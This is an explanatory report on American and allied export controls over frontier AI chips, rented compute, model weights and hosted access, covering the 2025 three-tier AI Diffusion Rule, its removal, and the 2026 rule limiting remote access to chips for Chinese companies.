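# Exclusive national or bloc access to frontier AI compute and model weights

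## What can be restricted: chips, computing time, weights and access

Exclusive access to frontier AI means that a state, or a group of allied states, keeps the strongest AI models or the means of making them for its own members. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached at the time. Most companies that build such models are American, and so are the leading designers of the chips they run on, so most of the rules are American, though China restricts some of its own technology. Whether a state or an alliance can keep the strongest AI for its members depends heavily on what it tries to withhold. It can withhold chips, time on chips that someone else owns, the finished model as a file, or use of the model over a network. Once shared, some of these are far easier to take back than others.

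### How developers make and run a model

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The developer starts with random numbers, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Many thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions or write software. The result is a file containing the weights. Running the model, called inference, means loading that file into the memory of chips and using the weights to compute an answer to a user's input, piece by piece.

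"Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training and serving roughly a billion users. In 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can skip both the experiments and the training. Running the model privately then takes few chips, though serving millions of customers still takes many. For example, a one-terabyte file of weights would just fit in the memory of eight Nvidia H200s, which hold 141 gigabytes each according to a table in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).

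### Four things a state can withhold

A buyer of chips controls them and can use them to train new models, run existing ones or rent them out to others. The seller can refuse repairs, software updates and sales of the next generation, but it has no practical way to get a chip back. Often no outsider knows where the chip is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and describes growing interest in Washington in methods for verifying a chip's physical location. Such methods could expose a diversion but would not by themselves reverse it. A mistaken sale does matter less over time, because any one shipment soon becomes a small part of the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

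Renting compute gives a customer much the same abilities as owning chips, for as long as the contract lasts. The customer can train its own model or run any weights it already has, while the chips stay in the cloud provider's building. The provider can close the account, and the governments of the countries where the data centre and the provider's headquarters are located may be able to order it to. The leading developers also depend on providers, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. Closing an account stops future work but doesn't affect a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded.

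Weights are the hardest of the four to give out safely. Whoever holds them and has enough compute can run the model without the developer's knowledge, train it further, remove its safeguards and make perfect copies. The developer controls the weights only while it is the sole holder. Once others have them, no one can verify that every copy has been deleted. A developer gives up control deliberately when it publishes the weights, creating an open-weight model, and loses control if someone steals them. A law can claim jurisdiction over every later copy, but enforcing that claim requires a court or customs office that can reach the holder.

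Of these, hosted access gives the user the least. The user sends requests over a network and receives answers, but the weights never leave the provider's servers. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them, check who the customer is and change the terms at short notice. It can also end the service within hours, because every request passes through its machines. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that Anthropic took the newer public model offline within a day of the letter. Users do keep the answers, however, and with enough of them can train another model. This practice, called distillation, transfers some of the ability that the provider meant only to rent out.

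Hosted access therefore best suits a government that wants to share with allies but keep the power to withdraw access later, and rented compute is the next best option. An ally that wants protection against withdrawal will instead ask for chips or weights.

### The American legal vocabulary

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department its power over exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the August 2026 text of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything inside the United States and every item of American origin anywhere in the world is "subject to the EAR". This jurisdiction allows BIS to require a licence, a government permission for a particular transaction or class of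 transactions, but does not by itself prohibit anything.

Whether BIS requires a licence depends first on how the Commerce Control List classifies the item, and then usually on the destination. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. In January 2025 BIS created 4E091 for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS also sets in advance how it will review licence applications. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), BIS moved H200-class chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, and in return asked applicants to identify their customers' remote users in listed countries of concern.

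The EAR defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export moves an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, so a Malaysian dealer who resells an American-designed server to China can break American law even if no American takes part. A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. It counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so letting a French engineer in San Francisco read controlled chip designs is legally an export to France.

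Most advanced AI chips are not shipped from the United States, since factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them. Two further rules extend American jurisdiction to goods of this kind. Under the first, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries, and for some products any amount is enough. The second, the foreign direct product rule, covers specified foreign goods that are the direct product of listed American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Because chip factories everywhere use American tools, this rule applies very widely. In the text of August 2026 it extended even to model weights. The weights of a model trained abroad in a data centre full of controlled chips could fall under entry 4E091, and remained there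 after their holder had fine-tuned or compressed them. However, BIS was not enforcing the entry.

A licence requirement can also depend on what the buyer intends to do with an item, which is called an end-use control. BIS issued an early example for AI in October 2022, when it restricted certain items intended for a supercomputer in China. BIS can also require a licence for named items or transactions by writing privately to a single company. This notice, known as an is-informed letter, needs no public rulemaking, so it can take effect within hours.

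These definitions fit the four restrictable things unevenly. Chips are goods, which export law has long covered. Weights travel like software, and the EAR no longer apply to most software and technology once someone has published it without restriction. Hosted access fits worst. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The EAR define a release of technology as an inspection that reveals it, or an oral or written exchange of it. A person who reads a chatbot's answers has not seen the weights, so a government that calls this an export has to argue that the capability itself is controlled. Reddie regards the point as open. Renting computing time raises a similar difficulty because the chips do not move.

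### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a number called total processing performance, or TPP. It became the main yardstick in October 2023, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the older criteria of entry 3A090 with two simpler paragraphs. The formula is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

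The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, which most of this literature uses as its unit, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many, about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 also gives about 15,800. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot move a chip across the legal line by quoting its speed at another precision.

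Total processing performance (TPP) does not account for memory. MUFG gives the H200 the same TPP as the H100, 15,800, because the two chips have the same processor, although the H200 has more and faster memory. Memory often limits how fast large models run. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold. Limits based on TPP alone will miss some of that difference.

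### Who holds the compute and the developers

AI compute has been unevenly distributed since measurement began. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiled data on large AI clusters so that governments could compare ownership and national position. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Germany, Japan and France, all strong in older kinds of supercomputing, had marginal shares. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such data give only a lower bound for China, where much goes unreported.

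Later work uses customs records to trace the chips instead. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together received about 18 per cent. The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024 and about 72 per cent in 2025. The Taiwanese report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) gives 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

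Counting by owner gives different figures again, since a company can build data centres outside its home country. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It puts the share owned by five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71 per cent. The US government can therefore reach most of the world's AI compute by giving instructions to five companies subject to US law.

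The developers are at least as concentrated. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover five frontier developers, all of which belong to American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute that one H100 supplies. In December 2025 the median estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The error bars are wide enough that the order of the first two is uncertain. Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which it calls roughly a third of the country's compute. That would give all of China about 2 million, not far above OpenAI alone. The comparison excludes any compute that Chinese customers rent abroad, and it is rough because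 the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

China is the only country besides the United States with a serious claim to the frontier. Poleg sorts the models in Epoch's database by country and finds that the two account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Other countries, including most American allies, mainly have to buy or rent what one of the two will sell. Exclusivity therefore matters to allies of the United States as well as to its rivals.

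### Three degrees of exclusivity

Policies that the press describes as "keeping AI from foreigners" can differ greatly in whom they exclude. National exclusivity admits only a state's own people and organisations. The American order of June 2026 against foreign use of two Anthropic models came close to this. Bloc exclusivity admits allies, on equal or lesser terms, and excludes everyone else or limits their access. The American plan of January 2025 to sort the world's countries into three tiers, since dropped, was an example. The mildest form of restriction denies the technology to named rivals and leaves other countries free to buy it. The chip rules of October 2022, which singled out China, began as this kind of restriction.

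The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain tools for restricting access by nationality, by rivalry and by alliance membership. Deemed-export rules depend on a person's nationality. Country Group D:5, which lists the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, can be used to deny access to rivals. Alliance membership matters when foreign companies share American technology with their own staff. Permanent employees who are nationals only of countries in Group A:5, a list of close partners, may receive the technology with little formality. For employees of other nationalities, the company may need to show, for example, that it has screened them for substantive contacts with D:5 countries.

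Each degree of exclusivity is hard to enforce for a different reason. A state that denies chips only to named rivals has to watch every lawful buyer elsewhere, since any of them could re-export the chips. National exclusivity removes most of those buyers, but the leading laboratories and their customers employ many foreigners at home, and a provider must establish the nationality of people it knows only as accounts. A bloc's restrictions depend on its members' laws. Japan placed advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, under export control in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024. For one class of these machines, BIS claims jurisdiction over any foreign-made unit that has any American content and is bound for advanced chip production. The claim doesn't apply if the country that first exported the unit has its own control, but it applies again if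 that country repeals the control.

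## The 2025 American plan to sort countries into three tiers

The most complete written plan for sharing frontier AI within a bloc dates from the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into close allies, countries under a US arms embargo, and everyone else. The press called these groups tiers. A country's tier determined how many advanced chips its companies could buy and whether they could hold the weights of the strongest closed models. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. BIS never enforced it, but its numerical limits show how much compute Washington was prepared to let a friendly country have.

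### A licence for every destination

Earlier chip controls applied to listed destinations, starting with China in October 2022 and expanding to more countries in October 2023. The new rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, including Canada and Britain. It covered every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, a little under a third of an H100's, and some weaker chips with high computing power for their size. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip packaged in Taiwan needed an American licence wherever it went next. Exceptions then allowed much of the trade to continue without a licence.

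When a rule lists forbidden destinations, a seller can ship to any other country unless it has reason to suspect the buyer. Under the worldwide requirement, the seller had to find an exception that fit the sale, and most exceptions required a certificate, notice or report from which BIS would learn where the chips had gone. BIS wanted that information because, according to press reports it considered credible, Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required.

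To protect the supply chain, a broad exception let private companies outside the embargoed countries receive chips without a licence. They could use the exception to develop, make or store chips, but not to train models on them.

### The exempted allies

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose the partners because their governments had taken steps against diversion and their companies worked in an environment that would encourage them to use advanced AI for shared security interests.

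A company could buy without a licence only if it was located in one of these places and both it and any ultimate parent had their headquarters there. According to the regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI law, the buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the top tier or rent such companies computing time for training a model whose weights the rule controlled. The seller had to file the certificate with BIS only if the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

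Cloud companies from the top tier also wanted to build elsewhere. For them BIS created an approval called Universal Validated End User, which let a company ship chips to its own data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries without a separate licence for each. In exchange it had to keep most of its compute at home or with allies:

- no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power could be outside the top tier;
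- no more than 7 per cent could be in any single country outside the top tier;
- an American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

BIS measured these shares against all the AI computing power owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so building more in the United States would have raised the company's limits abroad. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 outside the top tier, with at most 70,000 of those in any one country, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

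### Quotas for the middle tier

Any country that was neither on the list of allies nor under embargo fell into the middle tier, even if it was friendly to the United States, so India and Iceland had the same quota. The rule stated its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which National Law Review (2026) converts to chips at 15,832 TPP per H100.

| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
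|---|---|---|
| Small order, no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | about 49,900 |
| Ordinary licence, after an agreement between governments | up to 1,580 million per country for 2025–2027 | about 99,800 |
| Approved national operator | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

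The small-order exemption suited universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. BIS counted them against the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. These orders did not count toward the national quota, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

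Larger buyers needed a licence and had to attach a purchase order to the application. BIS would presume approval until the licences for a country reached its quota, then refuse the rest. The quota of 790 million TPP was a three-year total. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards it, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. A government could have its quota raised by up to 100 per cent if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the assurances more broadly, as bringing a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts into line with those of the United States.

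A company that wanted more could apply to become a National Validated End User, a status granted for one country at a time. Its allowance rose each quarter and did not count against the national quota. To keep any one company behind the frontier, BIS set the allowance about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allowance, so the rule put no fixed ceiling on what they could own there in total.

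BIS left the existing rules for the bottom tier unchanged. Applications to send chips to Macau or to the countries in group D:5, which include China, Russia and Iran, faced a presumption of denial. So did applications from companies headquartered in those places, wherever they meant to install the chips.

### A middle-tier cluster of 100,000 H100s

If Portugal, a NATO member in the middle tier, had wanted a cluster of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, the chips would have had a combined TPP of about 1,583 million.

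The exemption for small orders would not have supplied the cluster, because 59 unrelated buyers would each have had to use a full year's allowance, and they could not have transferred the chips to a common owner inside the country under the exemption. The ordinary quota covered half the cluster. An agreement between the two governments would have raised the quota enough to cover all but about 200 chips, but then no other Portuguese buyer could have obtained an ordinary licence until the end of 2027.

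The practical route was a national operator. Its allowance was 1,582.5 million TPP in the last quarter of 2025, a few dozen chips short of 100,000, and rose to almost 120,000 chips the next quarter. To be approved, the applicant needed a government-to-government arrangement, and it could lose its status if either government later withdrew. It had to have no ties to the militaries or intelligence services of embargoed countries, remove Chinese-made AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain, and give BIS a list of its customers. It also had to show that it could prove the chips had stayed in Portugal, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

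Portugal could instead have invited an American cloud company with universal approval. Because of the 7 per cent limit, the company would have had to own at least 1.43 million H100-equivalents worldwide. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute Anthropic was using in December 2025, so only a few of the largest owners could have qualified.

Both kinds of approved operator also needed permission from BIS to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the control threshold for weights, in any country outside the top tier. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach that figure in about a month if it ran at 40 per cent of its peak speed. An operator with such a cluster in Portugal would therefore have had the hardware to train a frontier model, but would still have needed BIS's permission to do so. Operators could train smaller models and run finished models for customers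 without restriction.

### The control on model weights

Entry 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose training compute as its measure because compute tends to rise with capability and because developers fix a compute budget before they begin training. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because weaker models were already stored on servers around the world, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. It also said it would consider better measures of capability as they appeared.

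Published weights were exempt. A company could also train a published model further without coming under the control, up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. A closed model's weights were also exempt if it took less compute to train than a developer would need to match the best published model, since a hostile government could download the published one instead. The threshold for control therefore depended partly on what other developers published. The exemption applied regardless of the publisher's nationality, so a Chinese developer could have freed a class of American weights from control by releasing a stronger model.

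BIS extended the entry to weights trained abroad because it reasoned that nobody could reach 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. A French company that trained such a model in France could have shared the weights with companies in the top tier, but it would have needed an American licence to give them to a Brazilian customer, and BIS would have refused that licence by default.

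As with chips, the restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered. An American company could store its own weights in Warsaw and serve Polish customers from there, but a Polish company could not hold them without a licence, even in a data centre in Berlin. The rule put no new restriction on hosted access, so customers everywhere could keep using the models over a network. BIS also exempted the permanent employees of top-tier companies from the deemed-export requirement, so a laboratory would not have needed a licence for each foreign engineer who worked with the weights.

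Top-tier companies that kept weights outside the top tier had to meet security conditions by 15 January 2026. The main ones concerned the building, the staff and the network:

- An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the data centre met the standard the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems.
- Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response.
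- The company could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.
- The weights had to stay on machines that no other organisation used, and the company had to cap how fast data could leave through any interface that reached them.

To guard against theft, the last condition applied to any interface that could transfer the weights out within six months. The company had to confine that interface to a narrow, closely reviewed function, such as answering users' requests. Copying a one-terabyte file in six months requires a speed of about 63 kilobytes a second. An ordinary office connection is many times faster, so in practice companies would have had to remove almost any general-purpose link to the weights.

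### The case for the rule and the objections to it

BIS justified the plan by arguing that a leak of model weights, for example to a terrorist group, would be hard to undo. Releasing the strongest weights and the largest clusters in stages would give governments time to learn what each generation of models could do before it spread. BIS also accepted that keeping everything in the United States would be a mistake, because American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and people elsewhere would find uses for AI that American companies would miss.

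Anthropic argued for the rule more forcefully than most. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to winning the competition with China and curbing chip smuggling, and asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen it. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it sells closed models and competes with Chinese developers.

The evidence of diversion supports part of this case. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, out of proportion to their economies. This is a good reason to monitor where chips go in Southeast Asia, but a weaker reason to give Portugal a quota.

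The top tier excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and Austria. On the day BIS announced the rule, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The practical complaint was that the rule divided the EU's single market. A German company could have bought chips freely for Munich but would have needed approval to move them to Vienna, although both countries apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports. BIS could have answered that each member state enforces that regulation itself, some better than others. But it published no country-by-country assessment with the rule, so excluded governments could not tell what they would have to improve.

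Chip makers objected to the ceiling on sales. Nvidia argued that the rule would make American companies lose their lead abroad without making the country safer. The quota would also have tightened over time, because BIS had fixed it in computing power for three years while chips kept getting faster. By the National Law Review's ratings, the 790 million TPP that covers 49,900 H100s covers only about 21,900 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or 14,600 B300s. A fixed quota would also have been a shrinking share of the world's growing supply. BIS had intended something like this for unvetted buyers, because it wanted to keep them well short of the frontier, but the quota would also have constrained countries with ordinary commercial needs.

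The rule would have had mixed effects on cloud companies. Its percentage limits favoured those that were already large at home. A company with 100,000 H100s, for example, could have put only 7,000 in any one middle-tier country. Oracle, which was expanding fast, argued that the rule would give most of the foreign market to Chinese competitors. Yet American companies would have had an advantage over local ones, because they would have needed only one approval for all eligible countries, while a national operator would have needed a new one for each.

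*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described how controls that began with China and a few other countries now governed who could import chips, how many they could import, where they could install them and how they could share what the chips produced. Much of the dispute was over whether Chinese suppliers could serve the excluded buyers. If they could not, the quotas would bring countries into agreements on American terms; otherwise, American suppliers would lose customers and BIS would know less about where AI compute was.

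### From non-enforcement to removal

According to the research firm Kharon, the Trump administration dropped the rule 48 hours before exporters would have had to comply, calling its requirements "burdensome". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it. BIS did neither for 18 months.

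In the meantime the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and exporters who ignored it were relying on a press release. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether this was lawful under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can then vote to overturn them. The GAO accepted that the Commerce Department had only "initiated" a rescission, so there was no final decision to rescind that it could review. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the act, and BIS had not submitted that instruction to Congress.

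BIS first tried to remove the framework formally by sending a final rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026, but it withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had listed the rule as rescinding only "portions" of the framework. In May, BIS reminded exporters that the older licence requirements, including those for companies headquartered in China, had applied throughout, according to a mid-year review by Miller & Chevalier (2026).

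BIS ended the plan through a rule on remote access to advanced chips, issued on 15 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists what the rule removed from 19 November: the worldwide licence requirement for chips, the exemptions for allies and small orders, and the approval scheme for data centres. BIS replaced these with narrower chip controls. It also deleted entry 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights, so a company no longer needs a licence under that entry to send unpublished weights to Warsaw or give them to a Polish customer.

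## Current American limits on chips and rented computing power

When BIS removed the three-tier plan in November 2026, it returned to the older aim of keeping advanced chips from China. It also extended that aim to chips that Chinese companies use but don't own, so a company that supplies a data centre abroad may now need a licence because of who rents the computing power there. Most American allies face no limit on how many chips they can buy.

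### The China controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China and Macau of advanced chips, supercomputers and the machines that make such chips, and created new foreign direct product rules to cover goods made abroad. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS also limited the help that Americans anywhere could give, even when no American goods were involved.

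The first version covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia could slow the connections and keep selling. Chinese companies also obtained restricted chips through third countries. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Shipments to the rest of the world also needed a licence if the chips were for an entity headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

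These limits did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These are one analyst's estimates, but they are consistent with customs figures, which show a surge in chip imports to Southeast Asia.

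Washington tried several partial remedies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who might train a large model useful for cyberattacks, as Mondaq's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer* (2024) describes. The AI Diffusion Rule would have blocked some training for Chinese customers by presuming that it led to an unlawful export of weights. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned that rule in May 2025 and issued only a warning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), suppliers were to treat the training of models for Chinese companies in rented data centres as a "red flag", meaning a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use that required further checks.

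### The data-centre threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the term official documents now use for AI.) According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

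The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The companies are those that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. To find the total, a supplier adds up the TPP of the chips to which those companies have access. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is

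12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the equivalent in newer hardware at 334 Nvidia B200 chips, or about five racks of 72. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer outside the embargoed countries import more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

No one could train a frontier model on so few chips in a useful time. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which BIS once controlled model weights. The limit restricts running finished models less. A Chinese company could rent 757 H200s, whose extra memory does not count towards TPP, without triggering the requirement. Those chips could hold 94 copies of a one-terabyte model, at eight chips per copy.

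An operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, and a digital link is enough. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from one operator, each is below the threshold, but together they exceed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether the operator must count the two rentals together.

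The restriction also applies to work that another firm does for a Chinese company. If a Thai firm rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shanghai, the data centre is providing that compute "for" the Shanghai company. The same is true if the Thai firm merely provides the Shanghai company with a model. An operator therefore has to learn what its customers use the compute for, which cloud companies have not usually needed to know.

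BIS exempted one large commercial use, recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A data centre may provide unlimited compute for these systems if the exporter files a report and the chips serve no other purpose. ByteDance could keep using rented American chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but it would lose the exemption for a cluster that also trained a chatbot. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system incorporating a generative model. Many companies now build such models into their recommendation software, so this condition could exclude a growing part of ordinary ranking work.

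The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not by its terms cover compute rented from an American data centre, because installing a chip in Texas is not an export. A Chinese company could rent ten thousand H100s there without triggering the new requirement. American authorities can investigate a provider at home more easily than one in Malaysia, but they have to know whom to investigate. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes that reporting as voluntary.

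### Checking the customer's customers

The rule makes it harder for chip sellers to claim they did not know how their chips would be used. "Knowledge" in the EAR already includes awareness that something is highly probable. A seller must now also obtain details of how the foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether people or companies in Macau or D:5 countries own or control them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. A data centre that protects its customers' privacy will therefore find it harder to buy chips, even if none of those customers is Chinese.

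The licence requirement continues after the sale. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and two years later rents 800 of them to a company in Beijing. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Norway, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Anyone who possesses the chips can be liable, even if they had no part in importing them, and American cloud companies' foreign sites are not exempt. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not remove the requirement either. A French-built server containing Nvidia chips is still controlled, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

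Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. BIS will review applications case by case. The deadline applies to centres that provide a "significant" volume of compute, but BIS did not define "significant". The obvious reading is the 12 million TPP threshold, though an operator with several smaller Chinese customers can't be sure that reading is correct.

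The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. BIS could also add the people and companies involved to its Entity List, which names those subject to special licence requirements.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other buyers were waiting. They could both be right, since Jefferies was estimating lost sales to particular customers and Kress was forecasting the company's total revenue. If Kress is right, the rule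 will move chips from data centres with Chinese tenants to other buyers with little loss of revenue for Nvidia, at least while chips are scarce.

### Five countries, the Emirates and foreign chip designers

A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a heightened risk that buyers there will divert them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will decide case by case and consider how well a country's export controls work and how far it cooperates on enforcement. Unlike the 2025 rule, this one sets no national quota. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting national security officials.

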